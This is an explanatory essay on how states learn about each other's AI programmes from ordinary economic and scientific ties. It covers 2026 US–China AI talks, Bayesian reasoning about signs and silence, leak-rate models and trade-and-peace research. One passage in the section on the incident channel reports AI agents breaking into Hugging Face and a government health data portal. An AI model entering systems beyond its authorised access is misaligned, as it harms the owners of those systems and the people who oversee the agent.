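# Informal transparency between states and its use alongside AI agreements

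## What informal transparency between states is, and where AI agreements stand

Informal transparency is what one state can learn about another as a by-product of economic, scientific or cultural ties, when no agreement requires anyone to disclose it. Its usual counterpart is formal verification, which consists of the declarations, inspections and other procedures that an agreement sets out for its parties to check each other's compliance.

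The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is an example of formal transparency. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. One of the banned Soviet missiles, the SS-20, had a first stage that looked from the outside much like that of the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty did not ban. A plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, assembled the SS-25, so a canister leaving the plant could in principle have held an SS-20. The treaty therefore let up to thirty American inspectors live beside the plant for up to thirteen years and watch its gates day and night. They could examine anything leaving the plant that was big enough to hold a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

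Suppose an engineer at an American AI company wants to know how good a laboratory in China is. She reads its papers and tries its public models. Its customers tell her what they pay and where its products break, and two of her colleagues used to work there. She may end up with a decent guess at the size of the laboratory's next model but no idea whether it has a contract with the army. Nobody owes her any of this information, and if the laboratory stops publishing next month, she has no one to complain to.

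### Three conditions

Informal transparency is information that people in one state learn about another as a by-product of ties kept up for other reasons, such as sales, investments, joint papers or friendships. No agreement between the two states requires its disclosure.

The conditions apply to both a piece of information and how it was obtained. An official might learn the number of chips in a foreign data centre from an inspector's report, a stolen document or a supplier who boasts about the order. Only the supplier's boast is informal transparency. The fact is the same in each case, but the source affects how far the official can trust it and whether he can count on getting it again next year.

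The literature has no settled term for informal transparency between states. Arms-control practitioners mostly use "transparency" for what a government discloses on purpose, either voluntarily or under an agreement. Political scientists often use it for the openness of a country's institutions. In *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord define it as the legal, political and institutional structures that make a society's internal workings visible to people inside and outside it. That definition is closer, but it describes a single country, whereas informal transparency depends on a tie between two. An open society reveals less than its laws allow if nobody trades or corresponds with it.

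Informal transparency is easy to confuse with several related practices. Formal verification fails the third condition because an agreement requires the disclosure. National technical means, the arms-control term for a state's own monitoring tools such as satellites and signals interception, fail the second because they work without the other side's help and need no tie to it. Espionage also fails the second because, although a spy may use a tie, the purpose of that tie is to obtain information, and the other side has not knowingly released it.

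Open-source intelligence is the collection and analysis of publicly available material, whatever its source. It overlaps with informal transparency. A laboratory's published paper is informal transparency when a foreign reader picks it up, and it becomes open-source intelligence when an analyst compares it with other papers and writes a report. Open-source analysts miss much of what foreign customers and former employees know because it never becomes public.

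A confidence-building measure is a voluntary, non-binding step, such as a notification or a hotline, that reduces uncertainty between rivals. Its aim is reassurance, so the rival is meant to learn from it. Two meetings between the American and Chinese armed forces in November 2026 are examples. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and later that month in Shanghai to review how the two sides had applied their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft.

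Track II dialogue means meetings between non-officials of different countries to discuss policy. It is called Track 1.5 if officials also attend in a private capacity. Societal verification means checking an agreement through reports by citizens, scientists and other private persons. It relies on the same people as informal transparency does, but gives them the task of reporting breaches of a particular agreement.

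### Hard cases

If a Chinese company sells shares in New York, American law makes it publish accounts, and an analyst in Washington can read in them how much it spent on servers. This is still informal transparency, even though the company has to disclose, because the third condition concerns agreements between states, and the company owes this duty to its investors and their regulator. Either government can change its listing rules or push the company off the exchange without breaking any promise to the other, so evidence that depends on domestic law can disappear when domestic politics changes.

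Published model weights, the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves, count as informal transparency even though the developer discloses them on purpose. The developer wants users and reputation, and what a foreign defence ministry learns by downloading and testing the model is incidental to that. The weights would not count if a government had them published to calm a rival. Publication would then be a confidence-building measure, or possibly a costly signal, which is an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would not accept the losses it involves.

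Informal transparency includes a real buyer who later tells his government what he saw, but not a spy who poses as a buyer, because the spy arranges the sale, or the appearance of one, to get the information. There is a grey area between these cases. If an intelligence officer briefs a real buyer before the trip and gives him a list of questions, the trip becomes a collection operation that includes a purchase. A reasonable test is whether the visit would have happened in the same form without the questions. Neither outsiders nor the host can usually tell, which is one reason governments grow suspicious of ordinary contact.

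Satellite photographs also fall outside the definition of informal transparency, whoever takes them. A government's own satellites are part of its national technical means. A picture that a research institute buys from a commercial operator is open-source material, but it comes from a camera in orbit rather than from dealings with the country it shows. The definition classifies evidence by origin, not quality, so a satellite photograph may still be the best evidence available.

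The last case is a private meeting that both governments know about and approve, such as scientists from two countries talking in a hotel. Approval alone doesn't make what they share formal, because the governments have allowed the conversation without requiring anyone to disclose anything. The same meeting can include both informal transparency and diplomatic messages. If a Chinese researcher mentions over dinner that her laboratory has trouble getting chips, that is informal transparency. If she repeats a sentence her ministry gave her, she is delivering a diplomatic message, and the listener should weigh it as one.

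### What there is to know about a state's AI

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the process of setting those numbers. Chips process huge amounts of text, images or practice tasks, and after each batch the training software adjusts the weights slightly to bring the outputs closer to a target. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Compute means the chips and processing capacity used to train models and later to run them.

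After training, a model's weights are stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. If the developer publishes the file, the model is called open-weight.

Compute is bulkier, but a state can use compute located in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report, describes steps the US Commerce Department took on 16 November 2026 to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The steps also cover chips in data centres in other countries, where Chinese customers can rent processing power. Counting only the chips in China would therefore understate what Chinese developers can use, by an amount that depends on their rental contracts.

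Security-relevant AI information means facts about AI that bear on military or strategic power. The main kinds are these:

- Computing capacity: how many chips of what quality a state's developers can use, where, and how much of that capacity goes to any one training run.
- Unreleased models, and what they can do. A developer may hold a model for months before the public sees it, and may never release it.
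- Training methods, including the data and the techniques that let one laboratory get more out of the same chips than another.
- Model weights: who holds copies of the file, and how well they guard it.
- Military uses, meaning which systems the armed forces have adopted, for what tasks, and how much those systems decide without a person.

Any agreement on AI would have to involve at least one of these, and governments have reasons to hide all of them. Information that proves compliance may also expose a weakness that a rival can exploit, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off.

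### The formal side as it stands

Few AI agreements exist to verify. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a Framework Convention on artificial intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States signed the convention, which is a binding treaty. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council member states, to enter into force. It matters little here because it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, it excludes national defence, and China took no part in drafting it.

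The AI agreement between the United States and China is political. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, describes this as the forerunner of the 2026 talks. The commitment is narrow and simple, recorded as a sentence in accounts of the leaders' meeting. It does not define human control, require either side to show the other anything, or set out a procedure for asking for information.

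The US and China resumed talks on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue on 24 September and said it took place during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced two further commitments. *Urgent* (2026), a 26 September notice from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists them as a dialogue to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. A White House fact sheet described the same two commitments but replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI", the name President Trump prefers.

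The dialogue obliges the two governments to meet and talk, and the channel obliges them to build a means of contacting each other. The public terms contain little else. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel and what each side would tell the other. The White House also gave no start date for the channel, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek trade report. Neither government's published terms provide for declarations, inspections or any other form of verification, so a government could comply fully with the September arrangements and disclose nothing about its AI programme.

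The channel probably could not work without further rules and staff. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant who spoke to VOA, the American state broadcaster, thinks each government would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the task. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an autonomous AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also speaking to VOA, expects a higher threshold, under which an incident would count only if it did grave physical or economic damage. His example is a cyberattack that an AI system carries out by accident and that puts a hospital out of action.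 Under Triolo's threshold, the governments might often notify each other about intrusions that hurt nobody. Under Chan's, they might go years without sending a message, and outsiders could not easily tell whether there had been nothing to report or the channel had been neglected.

Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models recently broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Chinese officials could learn of both cases from the press without a hotline, but press reports can't provide quick assurance while an intrusion is still under way. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would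 assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A working channel would help if the side receiving the assurance had some reason to believe it.

The channel also works only after something has gone wrong. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes this complaint in a 24 November column for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), and argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who leads the American side, had already gone some way towards that on 10 November, when he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that his remarks left open whether the incident channel was operating.

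How far any exchange can go depends a good deal on Trump, who set a limit just after the September summit. "I'm not looking to open it up," he told reporters, citing the American lead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Chan told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, though he grants that the dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure.

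### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. If his account is right, the agreement goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear commitment.

It is unclear exactly what they agreed, because Bessent describes the understanding in more than one way in the Reuters report. He says that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The first version would require human involvement even when a drone chooses a single target, while the last would let that drone fire by itself as long as a person had ordered the operation. Centrum.cz raises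 the same question of whether a commander's approval of the whole operation would be enough or someone must confirm each strike.

The Chinese account doesn't settle whether the two countries made a military commitment. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that they should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. That statement is about AI in general, and Centrum.cz found no specific limits on military systems in the Chinese foreign ministry's report of the meeting. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. The public evidence for a military commitment is therefore one American minister's description of a conversation, which may well be accurate. But if either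 country's military fielded a fully autonomous weapon next year, the other country would have no agreed text to cite in objecting.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Centrum.cz had already noted that no rules, or way of checking them, had been published. This kind of commitment is unusually difficult to check. Inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for an object several metres long that had to leave through a gate, but whether a person or a program approved a strike depends on software settings and on habits inside a command post, which photographs don't show. Until the two governments agree on a procedure, each can learn about the other's practice only through intelligence work or informal transparency.

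The Shenzhen summit does not seem to have counted as the promised round, since Caixin's column, published five days later, still describes the next dialogue as set for November. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and that preparations were going on under the trade consultations. The report appeared before that date, and there has been no public confirmation since then that the session took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

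## How ordinary contact becomes evidence about another state

In a hypothetical case, two states have promised each other not to train very large AI models in secret, but one starts such a project in a building it calls an ordinary cloud data centre. An engineer from the foreign firm that supplies the cooling equipment comes to repair a pump and notices that the halls need about three times the cooling of any cloud site she has worked on. She mentions this to her manager, who mentions it to an official in their country's trade ministry, who tells an analyst. The analyst thinks a training cluster is the most likely explanation. The government had thought a secret project very unlikely, and now thinks it somewhat less unlikely.

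Ordinary contact becomes evidence about another state in five steps. An activity leaves a trace, someone with a cross-border tie sees it, that person passes it on, an analyst interprets it, and a government revises its estimate. If each step worked four times out of five, independently of the others, only about a third of activities would change an estimate.

### Where the chain breaks

Some activities leave hardly any trace. Copying a file of model weights to a second building changes nothing a visitor could see, whereas a data centre draws power and gives off heat however its owner describes it. A state can also reduce a trace, for instance by spreading a training run over several sites, or create a false trace.

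Someone then has to be near the trace and recognise it. The engineer knew how much cooling a cloud site normally needs, but a visiting banker would have missed the trace. Foreign suppliers and researchers also tend to go where the contracts and interesting work are, which may be far from any military project. A state will also try hardest to use domestic staff and suppliers for the projects it most wants to hide.

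Most people who notice something odd have little reason to report it. The engineer's firm wants the next contract, she may have signed a confidentiality clause, and she may worry about what would happen to any friends she has at the site. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) points out that a secret told to a friend or relative may stop there, or spread a little further as a rumour that few outsiders hear. Institutions can also fail to share information with each other. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), international inspectors looking for undeclared nuclear sites depend on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. A government that knows something may therefore keep it from them.

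The analyst may have only a sentence or two of third-hand information, which could have several explanations. The site might serve a video platform, or its owner might have bought spare cooling because it plans to expand. "About three times the cooling" can become "a huge AI site" after two retellings, and the analyst can't ask the engineer what she measured if the official has withheld her name. The analyst's expectations also matter, since one who has warned about secret projects for years will probably give the pump story more weight than one who thinks the worry is overblown.

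At the last step, a government may ignore a good report or overreact to a poor one. Ministers who have just signed an agreement have a reason to hope that an analyst who reports a violation is wrong, while those who opposed it have a reason to hope the analyst is right. Even an apparent confession may not settle much. Hagen gives examples from the Kennedy assassination, about which several people made seemingly incriminating statements that remain hard to weigh.

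### Four ways a tie produces evidence

The engineer observed the cooling system directly, so her report doesn't depend on the owner's honesty, unless the owner arranged what she saw. But her report covers only one building on one day, and because she saw only cooling equipment, the analyst is guessing about what the chips were doing.

Much more evidence comes from disclosures that people make for other reasons. A company advertises for engineers who have run clusters of ten thousand chips because it needs to hire them. A researcher describes a training technique in a paper because she wants credit for it. These disclosures are fairly reliable where a false statement would defeat their purpose. An advertisement that misdescribed the job, for example, would attract the wrong applicants. But people also choose what to leave out, and sometimes what to exaggerate, with the same purpose in mind.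 A company looking for investors has an incentive to make its next model sound closer to completion than it is.

A costly signal is evidence about intentions. If a government lets its leading AI companies depend on customers in a rival country, it stands to lose that income in a conflict, so an observer can treat the dependence as some evidence that the government doesn't expect to start one, even if the government didn't mean it as a message. Economists have worked out when such inferences hold. However, even a very convincing signal of this kind doesn't show how many chips the government has.

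The last mechanism is the sudden absence of something normally visible. A laboratory that published every month stops publishing, or its staff no longer turn up at a conference they used to attend. This is evidence only if the observer has followed the laboratory long enough to know what is normal.

### The missing fission papers

The best-known example comes from the Second World War. Before the war, physicists published their work on nuclear fission openly and read each other's papers across borders. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov (1941) argued that a uranium chain reaction was possible and had military uses. He relied on recent research papers, "most of them published abroad".

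In 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Soviet armed forces, got hold of recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from them. He knew the field well, having discovered spontaneous fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei without an outside trigger, with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a nuclear weapon and had classified their results. He wrote to Stalin that April to urge a Soviet bomb project. The Nuclear Museum records that he also wrote to the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet project.

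Flyorov's inference was a good one. Fission was too new and too important for physicists in several countries to have lost interest in it at once. War might have explained part of the gap, since it delayed journals and moved physicists to other work such as radar, but it would not obviously have removed one subject from journals that still appeared. Flyorov could not infer how far the work had got. American physicists had begun holding back fission papers in 1940, about two years before the army took charge of building a bomb, so the papers would have been missing whether the Americans were only taking a precaution against Germany or already building a factory.

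The missing papers get too much credit in the popular story that Flyorov's letter launched the Soviet bomb programme. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence sources revealed the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, well before Flyorov wrote. The Wilson Center, which publishes documents from the period, attributes Stalin's decision to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943 to prodding from his own scientists and to intelligence reports. Even in Scientific Russia's account, Flyorov was recalled from the front in 1943 after confirmation by intelligence. He had interpreted the journals correctly, but the Soviet leadership could check his conclusion against reports from its spies.

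American analysts had much less evidence when they tried to follow the Soviet bomb project. The historian Holloway (1996) writes in *Physics Today* that in the late 1940s the United States had very little information about its progress, and that estimates of when the bomb would be ready differed widely. So much Soviet science was secret by then that one more missing paper would probably not have stood out.

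### How much a sign or a silence should count

Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision that a piece of evidence justifies. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of the evidence if the claim is true}}{\text{chance of the evidence if the claim is false}}$$

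The fraction is the likelihood ratio. When the claim is that a state is breaking an agreement, the ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the state is cheating as it is if the state is complying.

This example returns to the two states and again uses invented numbers. One government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has a secret project. If the project exists, the government thinks there is a 60% chance that some sign of it will come through ordinary ties within a year. If there is no project, there is still a 10% chance of something that looks like a sign, such as an oversized cooling order with an innocent explanation.

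Suppose a sign appears. The likelihood ratio is 60/10, or 6, so the odds of a project rise from 1:9 to 6:9, a 40% chance. The government should take the possibility much more seriously, but it is still more likely than not that there is no project.

Now suppose the year passes without a sign. The chance of seeing no sign was 40% if the project exists and 90% if it does not, so the likelihood ratio is 40/90, or about 0.44. The estimate falls from 10% to 4.7%. A quiet year is therefore evidence of compliance, provided the ties were good enough that a project would probably have produced a sign.

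If the two states cut most of their ties, the foreign engineers and customers go home, and the chance of a sign from a real project drops from 60% to, say, 15%. The chance of silence is then 85% if the project exists and 90% if it does not. Because these chances are nearly the same, silence barely changes the estimate.

| | Ties open | Ties cut |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sign in a year if the project exists | 60% | 15% |
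| Chance of an apparent sign if it does not | 10% | 10% |
| Estimate before the year starts | 10% | 10% |
| Estimate after a sign | 40% | 14% |
| Estimate after a silent year | 4.7% | 9.5% |

Cutting ties might also reduce false alarms, because fewer visitors could misread a cooling order. If false alarms fell in the same proportion, from 10% to 2.5%, a sign would again raise the estimate to 40%. Silence would still leave it at 8.8%, so silence would remain less reassuring than it was before ties were cut.

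The arithmetic is easy, but a government can get the inputs wrong. Nobody can look up the 60%, which is a judgement about how visible a hidden project would be, and the government may not revise it when circumstances change. If officials still assumed 60% after the ties had gone, they would put the risk at 4.7% when they should put it at 9.5%.

Another common mistake is to count one observation several times. Suppose the engineer's remark reaches the analyst through the trade ministry, a journalist and an allied government, and the analyst treats these as three independent pieces of evidence. Multiplying by 6 three times turns odds of 1 to 9 into 24 to 1, a chance of 96%. The correct figure is still 40%, because all three reports come from the same observation and the odds should be multiplied by 6 only once.

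Silence can mislead in the same way. Three quiet years with open ties would lower the estimate to about 1% if each year were an independent test. But a project with no foreign suppliers in its first year will probably have none in its third, in which case the later years add very little evidence.

### How many people can keep a secret

One way to estimate the chance of a sign is to ask how many people know about the project. Let $p$ be the chance that any one insider reveals it in a year, and $N$ the number of insiders. One insider stays quiet with probability $1-p$. If each decides independently, all of them stay quiet with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that at least one talks is

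$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

A large project can be likely to leak even if each insider is very discreet. If $p$ is 0.0005, an invented figure meaning that an average of one insider in two thousand leaks each year, a project with 2,000 insiders has about a 63% chance of a leak each year, and one with 200 insiders has about a 10% chance.

A leak also has to reach a foreign government that takes it seriously. If only one in ten did, the 2,000 insiders would have about a 10% chance of producing a usable sign, the same as 200 insiders whose every leak got through. Cross-border ties matter because they affect how many leaks reach foreign governments.

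In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the physicist Grimes (2016) tried to estimate $p$ from real secrets. He wanted to show that large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon have come out. He used three American scandals that insiders had exposed: PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which public health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated after a cure existed; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, and calculated the lowest leak rate consistent with that.

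| Secret | People counted as insiders | Years to exposure | Lowest leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | about 4 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | about 4 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | about 245 in a million |

The invented rate of 0.0005 is 500 in a million, twice the highest of these. With Grimes's figures, the formula gives a 39% chance of a leak in a year among 2,000 insiders at the FBI rate, and 0.8% at the PRISM rate. A year without a leak would therefore give a foreign government some evidence that nothing was being hidden at the FBI rate, but almost none at the PRISM rate.

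Grimes's full model differs slightly from the simple formula because it treats $1-(1-p)^N$ as the average number of exposures per year, $\phi$, and puts the chance of exposure within $t$ years at $1-e^{-t\phi}$. The difference is negligible when leaks are rare, but when they are common his model gives lower figures, such as 47% instead of 63% for the 2,000 insiders above. A reader, nmrqip (2016), found an error in the equations for a shrinking group of insiders in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Under those equations, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as people died. Grimes (2016) fixed them in *Correction* and noted that his conclusions had assumed a constant number of insiders.

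The estimates are a bigger problem. Hagen objects that Grimes sampled only secrets that came out. Nobody knows how many others have been kept, so the sample may make people look more talkative than they are. Grimes acknowledged that this might bias his rates upward, but thought his other choices more than made up for it, especially his generous counts of insiders. For PRISM, he counted the NSA's entire staff, although far fewer people would have known about the programme.

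That choice explains the entire sixtyfold gap between the leak rates for PRISM and the FBI scandal. Both lasted six years in his data, but he divided by 30,000 people for PRISM and 500 for the FBI scandal. If only 500 people at the NSA had known about PRISM, the two rates would be identical. Selecting exposed secrets pushes the estimates up, while the inflated headcounts push them down, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger. Hagen adds that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their results in medical journals, which a state running a secret weapons programme would not do.

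Even if the rates were right, they would not rule out a small project. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, says the same of any argument based on how hard it is to keep people quiet. Grimes calculates that, at his lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with only a 5% chance of exposure. But his rates concern leaks big enough to expose a secret to the public. A foreign government might learn something from a much smaller slip, such as a remark about working hours or a shortage of chips, and people probably make such slips far more often.

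The formula also assumes that insiders leak independently of each other, as Grimes (2021) states outright when he reuses the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. This is hard to believe of people on the same project. They have the same employer and fear the same punishment, and if the authorities arrest one of them for talking, the rest will hear about it. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* cites the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members lose little and gain a lot by defecting. The state that runs the project largely determines what they would lose or gain. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) see a similar difficulty with formal whistleblower programmes in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They consider the effectiveness of these programmes unclear because it depends on how many accomplices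 there are and how loyal they are.

In a last invented example, a government doesn't know how strict its rival's security is. There is a 50% chance that nobody ever talks, and a 50% chance that each insider has a 0.001 chance of talking in a year. The average chance per insider is still 0.0005, but the chance of a leak from 2,000 insiders is now 43% instead of 63%. With 20,000 insiders, the original formula makes a leak almost certain, but here the chance stops at 50%, because adding people makes no difference if security is strict enough to keep them all quiet.

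## What trade, investment and supply chains reveal

Trade leaves records whether or not an insider decides to talk. A chip maker knows how many chips it has shipped to a customer, and the customer's shareholders receive its accounts. People often merge the claim that trade and investment ties reveal a state's resolve, meaning how much it would give up to get its way in a dispute, with the claim that they reveal its capabilities and conduct, such as how much compute its developers have and what they use it for. Political scientists have plenty of data on trade and war, and have argued about resolve for decades. A government checking compliance with an AI agreement would care more about capabilities and conduct, on which there is much less research.

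### How a tie could reveal resolve

Most studies find that states with close economic ties fight each other less. The usual explanation is opportunity cost, meaning that neither side wants a war because it would destroy their trade. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, argued that this explanation generally fails, and that economic ties keep the peace by conveying information.

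Their argument starts from the fact that war is expensive. Suppose states A and B are in dispute over $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each of them $20. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each state, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. If both know these figures, they should settle.

But A may not know what a war would cost B, which could be anything from $0 to $40. B gains by claiming that the cost is low, because A will then offer it more. Since B would make this claim whether or not it was true, A learns nothing from it and has to guess. If B's cost is lower than A guessed, B may turn down the offer and fight. In this account, war comes from private information, which threats don't reveal because a state that is bluffing can easily make the same ones.

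Now suppose that peace also brings each side $10 in trade. Gartzke and colleagues argue that B would have as much reason to fight as before, because A also knows about the trade and will offer B $10 less. They make an exception for minor disputes, where breaking an economic tie could cost more than the whole dispute is worth.

On their theory, trade helps A judge whether B is bluffing, because B can damage it. A government that is ready to fight expects to lose the trade anyway, so it gives up little by cutting it early. A government that is bluffing would rather keep the trade. If B cuts trade, A can infer that B is probably serious and make a better offer. Capital should work especially well because investors scare easily. If a threat drives money out of the country that made it, the threat is costly and therefore easier to believe.

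Gartzke and colleagues give two historical examples. In the Agadir crisis of 1911, France sent troops to the Moroccan capital and Germany demanded compensation. Talks broke down in July, and France and Britain began to withdraw funds from German banks. Germany had a financial crisis in September and gave way in November. In 1956, after Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, the United States began selling pounds and threatened to block Britain's access to the International Monetary Fund. Britain ordered a ceasefire a day after the selling began. Both cases look at least as much like coercion as signalling. Britain may have stopped because it couldn't afford to go on, rather than because it had learned about American resolve.

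### The data and the dispute over them

The statistical test covers pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power, from 1951 to 1985. For each pair and year, Gartzke and colleagues recorded whether a militarised dispute began, meaning a threat, a display of force, an attack or a war. They then used probit regression, which estimates how factors change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

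An otherwise average pair of neighbours had a 1.05% chance of a new dispute in a given year. That chance fell to 0.28% if the pair's openness to capital and its exposure to foreign direct investment both rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much pairs typically differ. The effect is large, but investment data were missing for most pairs, so the full model uses 2,133 observations, compared with 20,990 in the basic one. Not every tie was associated with peace, since pairs in which one state had pegged its currency to the other's had more disputes in most versions of the model.

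The data do not record any signals. Gartzke and colleagues acknowledge that they test signalling only indirectly, by checking whether states that could send costly signals had fewer disputes. They take the result as support for signalling because, according to their proof, opportunity costs should not affect the chance of war.

Polachek and Xiang (2008), in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War*, found a mistake in that proof. The final version of their paper came out in 2010 in the journal that had published the proof. In the $100 example, Gartzke and colleagues had A offer B $30, which B rejects half the time, so A gets $50 on average. If A offers $40 instead, B accepts three times out of four, so the risk of war is lower and A gets more, $52.50 on average.

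With $10 of trade on each side, A has something of its own to lose as well. Its best offer is still $40, but B now gets $50 by accepting, which is enough even for a B that could fight at no cost. The chance of war falls from 25% to zero without anyone sending a signal. More generally, if B's war costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of war is

$$\frac{1 - c_A - b_A - b_B}{2},$$

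or zero if that is negative. Here $c_A$ is what war would cost A, and $b_A$ and $b_B$ are what each side gains from the tie. The more either side gains, the less likely war becomes.

Polachek and Xiang add that signalling depends on opportunity costs, since a government would prove nothing by breaking a worthless tie. Their result makes the older explanation possible again, but it doesn't show that governments never learn from costly threats.

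Kim (2013) tried to separate the two explanations in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* by looking at how the targets of threats respond. If a government depends heavily on trade with a rival and starts a dispute anyway, it shows that it will accept economic losses to pursue its aims, so the rival should be warier of retaliating. Kim found that the more the challenger depended on the trade, the less often the target reciprocated. More foreign investment and financial openness were also associated with governments starting fewer disputes, but either explanation could account for that.

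Dafoe and Kelsey (2014), in *Observing the capitalist peace*, looked for evidence that people involved in crises drew conclusions about resolve from market losses. They searched press reports and government documents on six crises, chosen because market signals should have been easiest to see in them. They concluded that such signalling may happen in major conflicts but probably explains little of the link between open capital markets and peace. Their study should count for more than another regression, because it tests the step that the regressions assume.

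The evidence that trade reduces conflict looks stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why. In *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how improvements in air transport relative to shipping raised trade between some pairs of countries for reasons unrelated to their politics. They found that more trade made conflict less likely and less intense between 1962 and 2014. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that doubling trade between two countries through cheaper air transport lowers their chance of military conflict by roughly 30%. Neither finding shows what, if anything, the trading partners learned about each other.

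### Why peace is not evidence of compliance

Some researchers treat the economic network as a means of communication. News can travel between two states that trade little with each other through a third that trades with both. Dorussen and Ward (2010), in *Trade networks and the Kantian peace*, found that both direct and indirect trade links were associated with less conflict. As world trade grew denser, particular third countries mattered less and a pair's general place in the network mattered more. They inferred the communication from data on trade flows and conflict. Their earlier work, *Inter Governmental Organizations and the Kantian Peace* (2008), made a similar case for shared membership of international organisations, which can partly substitute for missing diplomatic ties.

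Bearce and Omori (2005), in *How Do Commercial Institutions Promote Peace?*, came closer to testing whether information about capabilities matters. They compared three explanations for the finding that members of regional trade bodies fight less: war would cost members more, some of these bodies inform members about each other's military capabilities, and regular meetings between leaders build trust. Only the explanation based on leaders' meetings had statistical support. Bodies with attached military and security structures, which should have spread information about capabilities, did not have less conflict.

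None of this research shows that trade reveals whether a state is keeping to a technical limit, because the studies count disputes. A government could train models above an agreed limit for ten years without threatening anybody, and it would appear peaceful in these datasets.

Signals of resolve also tend to weaken the economic ties that make them possible. A government that proves its determination by frightening away foreign investors leaves fewer foreigners looking at its companies' books. The theory of costly signals therefore gives no general reason to expect states in a tense relationship to observe each other well. To assess capabilities and conduct, an analyst has to look at what particular suppliers, investors and customers can see.

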